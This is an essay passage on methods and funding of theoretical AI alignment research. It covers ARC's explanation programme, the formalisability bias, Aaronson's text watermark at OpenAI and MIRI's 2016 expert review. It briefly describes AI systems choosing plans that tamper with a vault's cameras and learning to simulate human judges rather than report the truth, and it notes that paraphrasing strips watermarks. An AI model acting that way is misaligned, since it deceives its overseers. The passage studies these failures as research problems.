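An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything a network computes while assuming only facts about the data it receives, and it prefers the simplest facts that suffice. It is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", but the claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts gives no reason to assume it. ARC also now wants one explanation, about as large as the network, that covers all the structure produced by training, and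 no longer plans to choose which behaviours to explain.

This seems a good answer to the question of where to draw the line, but it makes the task much bigger, as the reply concedes. Nobody can yet check whether it works. ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, according to a comment from the organisation on *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026).

In the post, Christiano describes two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, and he gives this less than even odds. An earlier post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, identified the search for explanations as the part of the plan most likely to fail. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of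 achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

### Who decides what is plausible?

Christiano's method depends on judging whether a failure story is plausible, and he has no exact test for that. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked him how he knows when a story is compelling enough to make him look for a new method. Shah's example was iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help people judge the work of more capable systems. Critics had pointed out early on that it might fail at tasks such as translation if the people knew only one of the languages.

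Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He also said he had probably always been able to tell a story about how iterated amplification might fail. Yet until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. So he did not always drop an approach at the first plausible story of failure, but also relied on his judgement of which failures he could repair.

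He replies that people can settle many disputes about plausibility by adding detail, as he did with the simulated atoms. He also points to cryptography, where researchers began with informal stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret, and only later arrived at exact definitions of security. But he accepts that traditional theorists in computer science have firmer grounds for saying what counts as a hard case, because they can write down every point and line of a troublesome network, whereas nobody can fully specify a story about the world. In alignment, checking a story often means asking whether a neural network could learn something, and a theorist may need help from people who train networks to answer that.

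### Counterexamples without probabilities

A second weakness is that a counterexample doesn't show how likely the failure is. Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that a method must not fail in the breaker's case, however unlikely that case is. If one method fails in a situation with a 1% chance of arising and another in a situation with a 60% chance, the game eliminates both, even though the difference would matter a great deal to someone who had to use one of them now.

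Part of the reply is that a case can be rare among all possibilities and still turn up often. Lists already in order are a tiny fraction of all possible lists, but people give them to computers all the time. Something similar can happen when an AI system searches for good-looking plans. Suppose that one plan in a million tampers with the camera, and that these plans look better than any honest one. A plan chosen at random would almost certainly be harmless. If the system compares ten million random plans and picks the best-looking, the chance that it picks one that tampers is

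1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

This reply works for failures that the search favours, but not for the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator, which get the same score in training. Christiano and colleagues showed that training could produce the human simulator, but someone has to train networks to find out how often it would.

### Useful methods that fail the test

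The game can also rule out measures that would do some good. For the vault, the obvious measure is to install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues call this sensible but refuse to rely on it, because a sufficiently capable system might defeat all the cameras. But the extra cameras might make a company with a less capable system much safer.

In 2021 Christiano wanted theoretical work on worst cases to go on alongside empirical research, because he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. In 2026 he presents ARC's programme as a backup in case existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He puts the chance of that at 20–30%, and he doubts that people would have time to invent a replacement in the middle of a crisis.

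Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the overall risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. A partial measure that cut it from 20% to 18% would do five times as much good, even if a breaker could defeat it in a minute. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that developers will apply them badly, and he calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

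## Choosing problems because they can be formalised

Before anyone can build or break an alignment method, someone has to decide which problem is worth solving. A theorist can reason correctly for years about a problem that turns out not to matter, as Turner thinks he did with his power-seeking theorems. Some critics believe theorists are especially likely to make this mistake.

1. Theorists prefer problems that admit theorems.
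2. Problems that admit theorems are less likely than others to matter for the safety of real AI systems.
3. So what theorists produce, and what they praise in other people's work, drifts away from what alignment needs.

Some researchers do prefer problems they can formalise. Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin is a complexity theorist, who studies how much computation different problems require. In an interview with Filan (2023), he recalled that he had worked on AI as a graduate student but left for quantum computing because in AI he could not make clean mathematical statements that answered the questions he wanted to ask. A supporter of agent foundations has similarly written that its researchers mostly study ideal agents because the mathematics for realistic ones doesn't exist yet.

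But a preference for theorems does not cause any drift by itself.

### An example with 100 problems

Suppose alignment researchers face 100 problems, of which 30 matter. A problem counts as formal if someone has stated it precisely enough that a theorem could settle it. Researchers try every problem once and get a result on half of the formal problems and 5% of the others.

If formal problems are less likely to matter, perhaps only 4 of the 30 important problems are formal, compared with 28 of the 70 unimportant ones. The expected numbers of results are

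important: 4 × 0.5 + 26 × 0.05 = 3.3

unimportant: 28 × 0.5 + 42 × 0.05 = 16.1

Only 17% of the results matter, although 30% of the problems did. Now suppose that formality is unrelated to importance, so that 9 of the 30 important problems and 21 of the 70 unimportant ones are formal. Formal problems still supply about four-fifths of the results, but exactly 30% of the results matter.

| Important problems that are formal | Unimportant problems that are formal | Results that matter | All results | Share that matters |
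|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 30 | 28 of 70 | 3.3 | 19.4 | 17% |
| 9 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 5.55 | 18.5 | 30% |
| 15 of 30 | 15 of 70 | 8.25 | 18.5 | 45% |

In the last row, important problems can be formalised more often than unimportant ones, so favouring problems that can be formalised raises the share of chosen problems that are important. The objection therefore depends on the claim that such problems are less likely to matter.

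Even when that claim is true, a theorist may be right to stay with formal problems. In the 17% case, ten attempts at formal problems produce about 0.63 useful results on average, compared with about 0.19 for the others, because formal problems are a third as likely to matter but ten times as likely to give a result. Preferring formal problems would reduce the number of useful results only if they were less than a tenth as likely to matter as the others.

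The critics could still have two good reasons to worry. Safety may require solving all 30 important problems, in which case theorists would soon finish the four formal ones and leave the other 26 almost untouched. People may also mistake many results for progress. In the 17% case, a reviewer who praised every result equally would give five-sixths of the praise to work on problems that don't matter.

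### Why formal problems might matter less

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who founded the computer science department at New York University's Courant Institute, gave one reason in an essay on the "pernicious influence" of mathematics on science. Tragesser (1998), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics*, dates the essay to 1962, and Uneasy Money's *Jack Schwartz on the Weaknesses of the Mathematical Mind* (2019) quotes it at length. Schwartz argued that mathematics can deal with a complicated situation only if it happens to depend on a few simple factors. Someone who looks for problems that admit theorems will tend to find such situations, or to describe others as if they were that simple.

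Schwartz gave the example of the hydrogen atom. A mathematician may work hard to solve the standard equation for it, then learn that the equation leaves out magnetic and relativistic effects, and that the corrected equation is also an approximation. Physicists expect such omissions and don't take the technical details of any one equation too seriously. He thought this scepticism was foreign to the mathematical approach.

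He also worried that people take a bad theory more seriously when it comes with theorems. As he put it, "an absurdity in uniform is far more persuasive than an absurdity unclad". The effort of applying a theorem also fixes its framing in people's minds, so they overlook anything that is not one of its variables. Turner's theorems, for example, had no variable for the process that gives a trained network its goals.

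One reader of Uneasy Money replied that the fault lies with people who forget a model's assumptions, not with mathematics. That is fair, but Schwartz was describing how mathematical work affects people's attention, and months of difficult calculation may make them more likely to forget the assumptions.

Gian-Carlo Rota, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a related complaint about philosophers who imitate mathematics. In *The Pernicious Influence of Mathematics upon Philosophy* (1991), he wrote that they could not get definitive answers to the old questions about mind and reality, so they "had to change the problems". He thought that words such as "mind" and "memory" are meaningful without exact definitions, and that people misunderstand them by forcing them to be exact. He added that mathematicians choose definitions partly for the theorems they can prove with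 them.

A theorist defining "deception" might have to choose between a definition closer to what worries people and one that gives better theorems. If she picks the second, she has changed the problem but kept its name. Something like this happened with "power" in Turner's papers.

Neither Schwartz nor Rota measured how often this happens, and Rota names hardly anyone who did it. One of his own examples also counts partly against him. Logic moved from philosophy to mathematics and found substantial uses in computer science. The drawback, he says, was that logicians gave up their claim to provide a foundation for mathematics, and few of them now think their subject has much to do with how people think. Changing the problem produced something valuable but did not answer the original question. That would be a bigger problem in alignment, where people need the original answer before they build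 a dangerous system.

### Selection by visible results

A field can also drift towards easy problems even when nobody in it prefers them. John Wentworth (2024) explains how in *The Field of AI Alignment*, beginning with an old joke. A drunk man loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. The streetlight effect is the tendency to work on a problem because it is tractable, and not because anyone needs the answer.

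In Wentworth's example, Alice and Bob are new graduates who get short grants or places on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the guarded vault. After a few months she understands much better why it is hard, recognises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy-related work. Bob works on debate between AI systems. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he is making progress on something but can hardly measure how it affects humanity's chances of survival.

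The 100 problems suggest how strong this selection could be. Suppose that in the 17% case 100 newcomers each pick a different problem, and only those who get a result stay in the field. At first 32 of them work on formal problems. About 16 of these stay, along with three or four of the other 68, so the proportion working on formal problems rises from 32% to 82%. If those who stay keep working on the same kind of problem, it reaches 98% after a second round, even though no newcomer preferred theorems.

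Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could still turn out to be the right ones. Selection explains why a field fills up with them, but not whether they matter. He assumes that most alignment researchers are looking under the streetlight, and refers readers who disagree to arguments elsewhere.

Wentworth thinks selection is the largest part of the explanation, but that individuals also flinch from hard problems. Carol, another invented researcher, notices that tampering with the vault's sensors could hide a failure, so nobody could learn from it. She wonders whether a method could work without reliable sensors, but within seconds she sees that she has nowhere to start and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she may justify this by adding a simplifying assumption, or by saying that the easier problem will help a little or will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the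 rest. Most often, he thinks, she never asks whether the easier problem helps, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

Wentworth admits that he is speculating about what other people think. His account is also hard to refute, because he expects people who flinch to find a new excuse whenever someone argues them out of the last one. Mathematicians routinely add simplifying assumptions to get started on a hard problem, so a fairer test might be what they do with those assumptions later. Turner later dropped the assumption of optimality but kept the more doubtful step of counting all cases equally.

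This criticism is aimed at most of the field, including much experimental work. Wentworth thinks people with a strong technical background are less likely to flinch from the hard problems because they can see how to approach them. He had this impression of most participants at ILLIAD, a theory conference, though he says theorists are not the only people who make progress. If he is right, mathematical training could protect people from the streetlight effect by making more of the important problems approachable. He does not compare what theorists and other researchers work on.

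His examples also show how hard it is to say which side theory is on, since debate, Bob's supposedly easy topic, came partly from theorists. In *OpenAI!* (2022), Aaronson credits the original debate paper with helping to bring ideas from complexity theory into AI safety.

### Theory as the streetlight

One commenter on Wentworth's essay, a self-described outsider to the field, was half-tempted on some days to turn the accusation of streetlighting against all theoretical alignment work. The commenter thought that its toy models leave out the details that would show whether an approach is on the right track, and that the mathematics makes claims about the real world look more rigorous than they are. The commenter suspected that the physicists Wentworth admires do well because experiments show them when they are wrong. Where they lack experiments, as in string theory, they still argue about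 whether the work is worth funding. The commenter admitted that these criticisms were somewhat unfair and did not fully endorse all of them.

Someone replied that all mathematics is like this, since its usefulness depends on how well a model fits the situation. In another discussion, the same critic argued that people hear about the elegant mathematics that later became useful, but not the far larger amount that never did. Another participant answered that most experiments produce nothing useful either, and that a few theoretical successes, such as Turing machines and information theory, have been valuable enough to make up for many failures. The example of the 100 problems counts every result that matters as equally valuable. If one formal result in a hundred were as important as Turing's, it would hardly matter that most of the others were useless.

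The critic answered that a failed experiment at least shows the researcher that an idea was wrong. A theorist who can't think of any experiment that bears on her work may never find out. This difference seems more important than the number of failures on each side, and it fits Turner's case.

In 2023, David Manheim defended mathematical safety work with arguments that mostly don't depend on it being useful soon. Nobody knows how long it will take to build very powerful AI, and if it takes decades, slow foundational work has time to produce useful results. Also, methods that can align the first systems with roughly human abilities may fail for systems that far exceed them, and people would then need a theory begun years earlier.

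He also argued that theory was not taking much away from other work, because safety research on language models was no longer badly short of money and people who are good at mathematics are not all equally good at machine learning. In the example, a theorist who switched from formal problems to the others might succeed much less than 5% of the time. This is perhaps his best argument, although it is a stronger case for letting existing theorists continue than for training new ones.

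Manheim's claim that experimental researchers already rely on foundational work is less convincing. When a reader asked for examples, he mentioned research on deceptive systems and on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. The reader objected that neither idea had started as mathematics, and Manheim replied that the reader was defining mathematics too narrowly. But if "mathematical" includes informal thinking about imaginary agents, the examples do not help to show that formal problems matter.

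### A complexity theorist at OpenAI

Aaronson has described in some detail how he, a theorist, chose alignment problems. He had known about the field since about 2006 but kept his distance. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), he explained that scientists need either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory so they can find out when they have gone wrong. He thought alignment had neither until systems such as GPT-3 gave researchers something to experiment on. In *Reform AI Alignment* (2023), he advised starting where you can make progress, whatever the worry.

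When readers of Aaronson's blog asked what would persuade him to work on alignment, he said he would need "an actual potentially-answerable technical question", even a small one. He added that he had a terrible record of working on topics merely because he felt he should. Aaronson recounts that Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and got in touch. In 2022 Aaronson took a year's leave to join the company, which was eventually extended to two years, according to his *Openness on OpenAI* (2024).

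At OpenAI, Aaronson looked for projects that the company could use in current systems, that addressed a real safety worry, and to which theoretical computer science could contribute. He had feared that no project would meet all three conditions. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, encouraged his concrete projects but kept asking him for the mathematical definition of goodness. Aaronson promised to keep thinking about it, but found it hard to make progress on such large questions.

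Aaronson's main project was a watermark for text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the company's server then picks one at random according to those probabilities. He proposed replacing the random pick with one that looks random but depends on a secret key, so that someone with the key can later recognise the text as the model's.

In a simplified version, the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens. The key and the few preceding tokens determine a score between 0 and 1 for each, and the server picks the token with the higher score. The scores average about 1/2 in ordinary text and about 2/3 in watermarked text, because 2/3 is the average of the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1. Over 100 tokens, the average for ordinary text typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.03. An average of 2/3 differs by almost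 six times as much, so it is very unlikely to occur by chance.

If the next token is uncertain at only one position in ten, the difference shrinks to a tenth and the detector needs about 100 times as much text. Aaronson could prove a general bound on how much text a detector needs, given how uncertain the next token usually is. He was pleased that the proof involved the digamma function and the Euler–Mascheroni constant, both familiar to number theorists. Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a prototype for which a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough. The watermark survives small edits, but anyone can remove it by having another AI paraphrase the text.

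Aaronson could analyse the scheme because it is a wrapper around the network and uses only the network's probabilities. For the same reason, it gives no information about any goals the network might have. He still chose a real problem, because cheats and propagandists mostly need to hide that an AI wrote their text.

The main obstacles to deploying the watermark were not mathematical. Aaronson told Axios in *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) that OpenAI had been wary of offering a public detector because attackers could use it too. His *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* (2025) adds that OpenAI never deployed the watermark, partly because it feared customers would leave. Google DeepMind deployed a very similar one, SynthID, but limited access to the detector. Aaronson told Axios that watermarking would not "save the world from the Terminator" but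 was at least a start.

Another of Aaronson's projects fits the critics' description better, because its formal question was attractive but only loosely connected to the worry that was supposed to motivate it. He wanted a theory of learning in situations where a wrong guess is fatal, as in the computer game Minesweeper, and thought it would be extremely interesting to prove bounds on the chance of winning the game with perfect play. He said he did not know whether this would feed directly into AI safety.

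His general defence of small problems compares them with work on the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nobody has settled it, but he told Filan that researchers have solved many problems that, as far as he could tell, any eventual proof would have to deal with. He sees work on the safety of current language models in the same way. His argument depends on AI systems getting better at deception gradually, as he expects, with clumsy attempts long before dangerous ones. He agreed that the problem would sound impossible if systems went suddenly from harmless to secretly plotting. His approach is a reasonable bet on gradual change, but small results about weak systems might be of little use if the change were sudden.

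Aaronson has since started a research group on theoretical computer science for alignment. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy recommended the group's grant of $1.65 million over three years. When he announced the group, a reader objected that looking for places where proofs might help was not enough, and that the choice of approach had to be justified separately, even if that meant avoiding proofs altogether. Aaronson answered that theorists had created the foundations of modern cryptography, so it was at least worth finding out whether they could help with alignment. He also said that he was not a software engineer, so his main alternatives were moral philosophy and political advocacy.

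Aaronson also passed on an argument from Sutskever and others that, when safety is the concern, trying something and seeing it work is no longer enough. These are good reasons for him to do theory. A funder deciding how much theory to pay for would also want to know how often it addresses problems that matter.

### When theorems become cheap

In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson said he could easily imagine AI systems proving lemmas for people like him in about five years. OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts less than four years later. If AI systems can prove theorems easily, theorists no longer have to favour formal problems to get results, but other people may see an even greater number of formal results.

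If AI systems solved every formal problem in the 17% case, researchers would have 4 + 1.3 = 5.3 important results instead of 3.3. But they would have 35.4 results in total, so the important share would fall to 15%. Formal problems would supply 90% of all results. If funders kept rewarding visible output, as in Wentworth's story, the selection in favour of formal work would become stronger.

The gain depends on what people do with the time they save. If they used it to double their success rate on the other problems, from 5% to 10%, they would get 4 + 2.6 = 6.6 important results, twice the original number. They could also use it to judge relevance. A reviewer who correctly classified 80% of both the important and the unimportant results would keep about 4.2 of the important ones and 6 of the others. About 41% of the results she kept would be important, compared with 15% before her review.

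Theorists may not stay good enough at this sorting. Rota thought that perhaps the most important step in solving a mathematical problem is working out how earlier attempts went wrong. A theorist who struggles with a proof for a year learns which assumptions it needs and why. If they instead receive the finished proof in an afternoon, they may know what the assumptions are but not why the proof needs them, and so be worse at noticing which ones a real system violates.

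Theorems that take little effort to prove are also weaker evidence that their subject matters. When a proof took months, readers could infer that at least one capable person had thought the question worth the time, although Turner's case shows that this was never a safe inference. Readers can't infer this from a machine-made proof, and those who haven't got used to the change will probably give some of the new results too much credit, for the reason Schwartz gave.

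Theorists could gain most from AI systems when choosing definitions. A theorist studying deception could write down ten definitions and have an AI system work out what follows from each. She would have less reason to settle for the one whose theorems are easiest to prove, and she could reject any with plainly absurd consequences. That would answer part of Rota's complaint, provided she then asked the people worried about deception which definition described what they feared.

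## Agent foundations and the expert review of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, asked a dozen experts to assess mathematical work from one small research institute. Open Philanthropy published its reasoning and many of the reviews. The institute's director had written down beforehand what he expected the reviewers to think. These documents show in unusual detail how technically trained people judge alignment research that consists of theorems.

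### What agent foundations studies

In 2013, agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised reasoners and decision-makers, became the main work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The research is meant to clarify what an aligned AI would have to be. Nate Soares, MIRI's director at the time of the review, describes the approach in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). Researchers imagine designing an aligned AI, perhaps one that runs on a computer the size of Jupiter, and look for obstacles that they don't know how to overcome even in principle.

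One such obstacle concerns self-trust. Suppose an operating system may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Before installing a new version, it could require a proof that the new version will leave the file alone. But the new version will install later versions based on its own proofs, so that proof must also show that whatever the new version proves is true. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a consistent logical system that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

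In 2015 Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a partial workaround for this in HOL, a proof assistant. Their system assumes that n extremely large sets exist. Each level of trust uses up one of these assumptions, so a program can check a successor that checks its own successor, and so on for about n levels.

Other researchers in the field study decision theory, including how an agent should choose when exact copies of it face the same choice. Others study logical uncertainty, the subject of four of the five results that Open Philanthropy examined.

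### Probabilities for statements that can be proved

One reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) uses the digits of π to explain logical uncertainty. Nobody knows the digit in position 10^100. A sensible person would give the statement "it is a 7" a probability of about 1/10, but classical probability theory doesn't allow this.

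The reason takes two lines. If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let A be the axioms of arithmetic that some proof uses, and let B be the theorem it proves. Anyone who is certain of the axioms has

1 = P(A) ≤ P(B), so P(B) = 1

Every provable statement therefore gets probability 1, and every refutable statement gets 0. A long enough calculation would settle the digit of π, so the statement about it must already have probability 0 or 1. A reasoner who obeyed the rules would have to know which without doing the calculation.

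One of Open Philanthropy's advisers pointed out that this follows only if the probabilities are logically consistent. Otherwise, someone could assign unrelated numbers to "φ" and "not φ". Soares agreed but replied that such numbers would not help anyone reason about logical claims. A useful theory has to require some consistency, but not perfect consistency.

MIRI's researchers first managed this in two ways. *Inductive Coherence*, one of the papers under review, gives a method that respects logical relations, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, another, gives a method that learns from patterns. For example, after seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner should think a distant digit is as likely to be a 5 as a 3. The simple versions of the two methods conflicted, and reconciling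 them led Scott Garrabrant and colleagues to logical induction later in 2016.

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every share, while a separate program keeps proving theorems. Traders, which are programs that run reasonably fast, can buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, where the possible outcomes are those that the theorems proved so far do not rule out. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader can exploit the reasoner.

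Suppose the reasoner prices φ at 50 cents and "not φ" at 40 cents. A trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of receiving $1. If the reasoner kept making this mistake with new statements, the trader's profit would grow forever, so the criterion requires the mistake to die out.

The same pressure makes the reasoner's prices reflect patterns. Suppose it keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for digits nobody has calculated yet, and a tenth of them are sevens. A trader who sells 1,000 such shares receives $150 and pays out about $100. The trader could repeat this indefinitely by limiting how much it has at stake at any time. The price therefore has to move towards 10 cents, unless some efficient program can predict the digits better than that.

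Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion. Roughly, it searches each day for prices at which a combination of traders with limited budgets can't profit, but it is far too slow for practical use. The criterion also allows any finite number of mistakes, because it rules out only unlimited profits. If the reasoner misprices φ and "not φ" by 10 cents on only 50 occasions, a trader earns just $5. Logical induction guarantees good probabilities eventually, but not by any particular date.

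### Research without experiments

Alex Altair, who works in agent foundations, argues in *Agent foundations* (2025) that the field is neither ordinary mathematics nor ordinary science. It studies agents, which exist in the real world, so a theorem can be valid and still miss what matters about them. But its methods are almost entirely mathematical, and its researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

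Altair has trouble thinking of an experiment that would help him. Powerful agents don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for a test, and he thinks existing models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand. A chemist needs observations because the laws of matter could have been otherwise. With AI, he says, people already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and are trying to work out what follows from them. He compares the work to Alan Turing's theory of computation, which Turing didn't need experiments to develop.

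The comparison drew two good objections. Altair had presented Turing as trying to understand computation so that he could build better machines, though Altair said he was not very confident of this. One reader pointed out that Turing had been answering a question in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and that others later found the answer useful for building computers. Another reader thought computation might be a rare case of an everyday idea with a neat mathematical definition. Attempts to define many other ideas have all failed, and nobody knows which group agency belongs to.

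A harder question for Altair was why he can't test his theory on agents that already exist. People behave like agents in some ways and not in others, and so do current language models. A theory of agency ought to specify which ways, and someone could check whether it is right. Altair replied that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality and fully intends to apply his results. But after a little over three years, he had no theory that made strong claims, so there was nothing to check yet. He would not be surprised if developing one took a few more years.

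That is a reasonable answer for one researcher at an early stage, but it gives a funder little basis for a decision. Experiments are also sometimes possible. Another commenter had used ideas from this area to predict that language models would approximate a certain ideal predictor fairly well without special training. He reported that they apparently did, though he called the connection very loose.

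### What Open Philanthropy asked, and whom

For years, Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's research hard to assess because few people outside the institute had the right background. For the review, MIRI supplied what it considered its best results from 2015 and 2016.

| Result | Subject | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Self-trust | One |
| *Optimal Predictors* (unfinished draft) | Logical uncertainty | Two |
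| *Inductive Coherence* | Logical uncertainty | Two |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Logical uncertainty | Two |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Logical uncertainty | None |

The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them also read each of the first four papers. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential at that stage, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who managed Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, heard it presented and reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, especially why it should matter for safety.

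The two groups had different jobs. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, wrote in an email that Soares reproduces that the outside reviewers would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new the results were, how hard they were to get, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited computation. He expressly excluded the question of whether the results reduced the risk from AI.

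That question went to the advisers. They first judged how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, whatever the agenda's merit, and then how much additional results of this kind would help with AI risk. The design was sensible because professors who had never thought about AI risk didn't have to guess at relevance. But it left the judgement of relevance to four advisers and a few Open Philanthropy staff, who met for a day to compare impressions.

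### The verdict

Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewers' view of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Its advisers thought the whole output was comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and that a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

The HOL paper was an exception. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. Reviewers disagreed about *Optimal Predictors*.

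The advisers generally didn't think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI (AI that profoundly changes society) arrived within 20 years through deep learning (the training of large neural networks). Some advisers thought versions of MIRI's approach could have significant value if pursued well. Open Philanthropy called its overall view of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative.

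Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. Despite what it called strong reservations, it gave $500,000 for one year. Its reasons had little to do with the five results. It thought that it might have misjudged the research and that, if so, few other funders would support the work. It also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was doing so, and thought the grant could bring more technical people into the field. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

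The grant therefore doesn't show how good the mathematics was, because a funder that doubts a line of research may still pay for some of it as insurance.

### A gap in a proof

The review worked best when it checked correctness. One outside reviewer found several problems in the proof of Lemma 7, which the main theorem of *Asymptotic Convergence* depends on.

One of them concerned a proof that used an inequality to limit the probability that a total reaches some number M. The inequality holds when M is fixed in advance, but the proof applied it to a number that depended on chance. To see why this fails, let M be the total itself. The total is then certain to reach M, although the inequality may give a probability below 1. To repair the proof, the reviewer suggested proving the bound separately for each fixed number.

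A second problem was that the proof seemed to assume that knowing the length of a certain sequence of predictions revealed nothing about later events, even though the length depended on those events. The reviewer also noted that the paper gave no proof for its claim that a series of random quantities was a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the present state. The reviewer suspected that considerable effort could repair everything, but said that as the paper stood, nobody could be sure its results were valid.

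Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications confirming that the quantities depended only on earlier observations and that they did form a Markov chain, and MIRI updated the paper. Soares didn't mention the point about the inequality in his short reply.

The same reviewer also asked why the paper hadn't used a standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records so far. Soares answered that this method fails on an example in the paper. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once, writes the result down 1,000 times, and shows the forecasters nothing until the end. If the coin lands heads, the standard method strongly favours a forecaster who always says "heads" over one who always says "50%", because it counts 1,000 correct predictions when the first forecaster has been right about only one toss.

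The second outside reviewer drew a different conclusion from the same example, which shows that a good forecaster can do badly in a particular run of events. This reviewer thought that the usual measure of success, which averages over all possible runs, still worked, while MIRI's researchers thought it had to be abandoned. By this point they disagreed about which definition to use, which no proof could settle.

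The reviewers also disagreed about how difficult the work was. The first reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in a month or two. The second reviewer thought a competent graduate student would need a day or two. In a discussion under MIRI's 2016 fundraising post, Soares wrote that the original proof had taken less than a week. He thought the reviewers had measured the wrong thing, because the hard part was noticing that an ideal reasoner needs two separate abilities and that the obvious ways of providing them conflict.

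### Relevance and forecasts of AI

Checking a paper's mathematics could not settle whether it was relevant to AI safety. Both advisers who read the HOL paper respected its technical work. One called it a meaningful step forward on its problem and about as promising for safety as other proposals. The other found it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research.

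The second adviser argued that future AI systems would probably reason by rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped, so Gödel's obstacle would hardly affect them. If AI instead worked by proving theorems, it would probably take much longer to arrive, and people could find easier ways round the obstacle in the meantime. Soares replied that a rule of thumb that approximates something unworkable probably won't work well either.

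The adviser who read *Inductive Coherence* objected that the paper described what a reasoner does eventually, while a real system thinks for a limited time and then acts. A system that satisfied the paper's definition could be dangerously overconfident until it had done more computing, while one that missed some patterns could still be safe if it knew how uncertain it was. The objection also applies to logical induction, because its criterion allows any finite number of mistakes.

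As a better model of safety research, this adviser suggested double Q-learning. In ordinary Q-learning, an AI system estimates how good each available action is and takes the highest estimate as the value of its situation. Suppose two actions are both really worth 0, but each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one estimate will be too high in three cases out of four, so the average of the higher one is

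3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−1) = 1/2

On average, the system overestimates the value of the action it chooses. Double Q-learning uses one set of estimates to choose the action and an independent set to value it, which brings the average back to 0. Researchers found this fault in a method already in use, and fixing it made real systems perform better.

Soares agreed that this was good work, but expected other machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. Neither he nor the advisers expected people to understand in any principled way how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. By his account, he disagreed with the advisers because he thought it would be very hard to make such systems safe without that understanding, and that basic research had a better chance of changing what kind of AI came first.

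Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are neural networks, and developers only partly understand how they reason. The advisers' forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Soares's hope of steering the field towards more principled designs hasn't come true. His other claim, that systems nobody understands will be very hard to align, is still unresolved, and it matters more for the value of his research programme. If he is right, the success of deep learning makes the lack of a theory more worrying, but it doesn't show that MIRI's theory would have helped.

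Soares was also unusually frank about how his team chose its problems. He wrote that the choice is largely a matter of mathematical intuition, and that the reasons behind such intuitions are very hard to pass on. He hoped that a record of solved and unsolved problems would eventually let other people judge these intuitions. Number theorists have such a record, but MIRI did not yet have one in 2016, when it was asking funders to rely on its intuitions.

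### Predicting the reviewers

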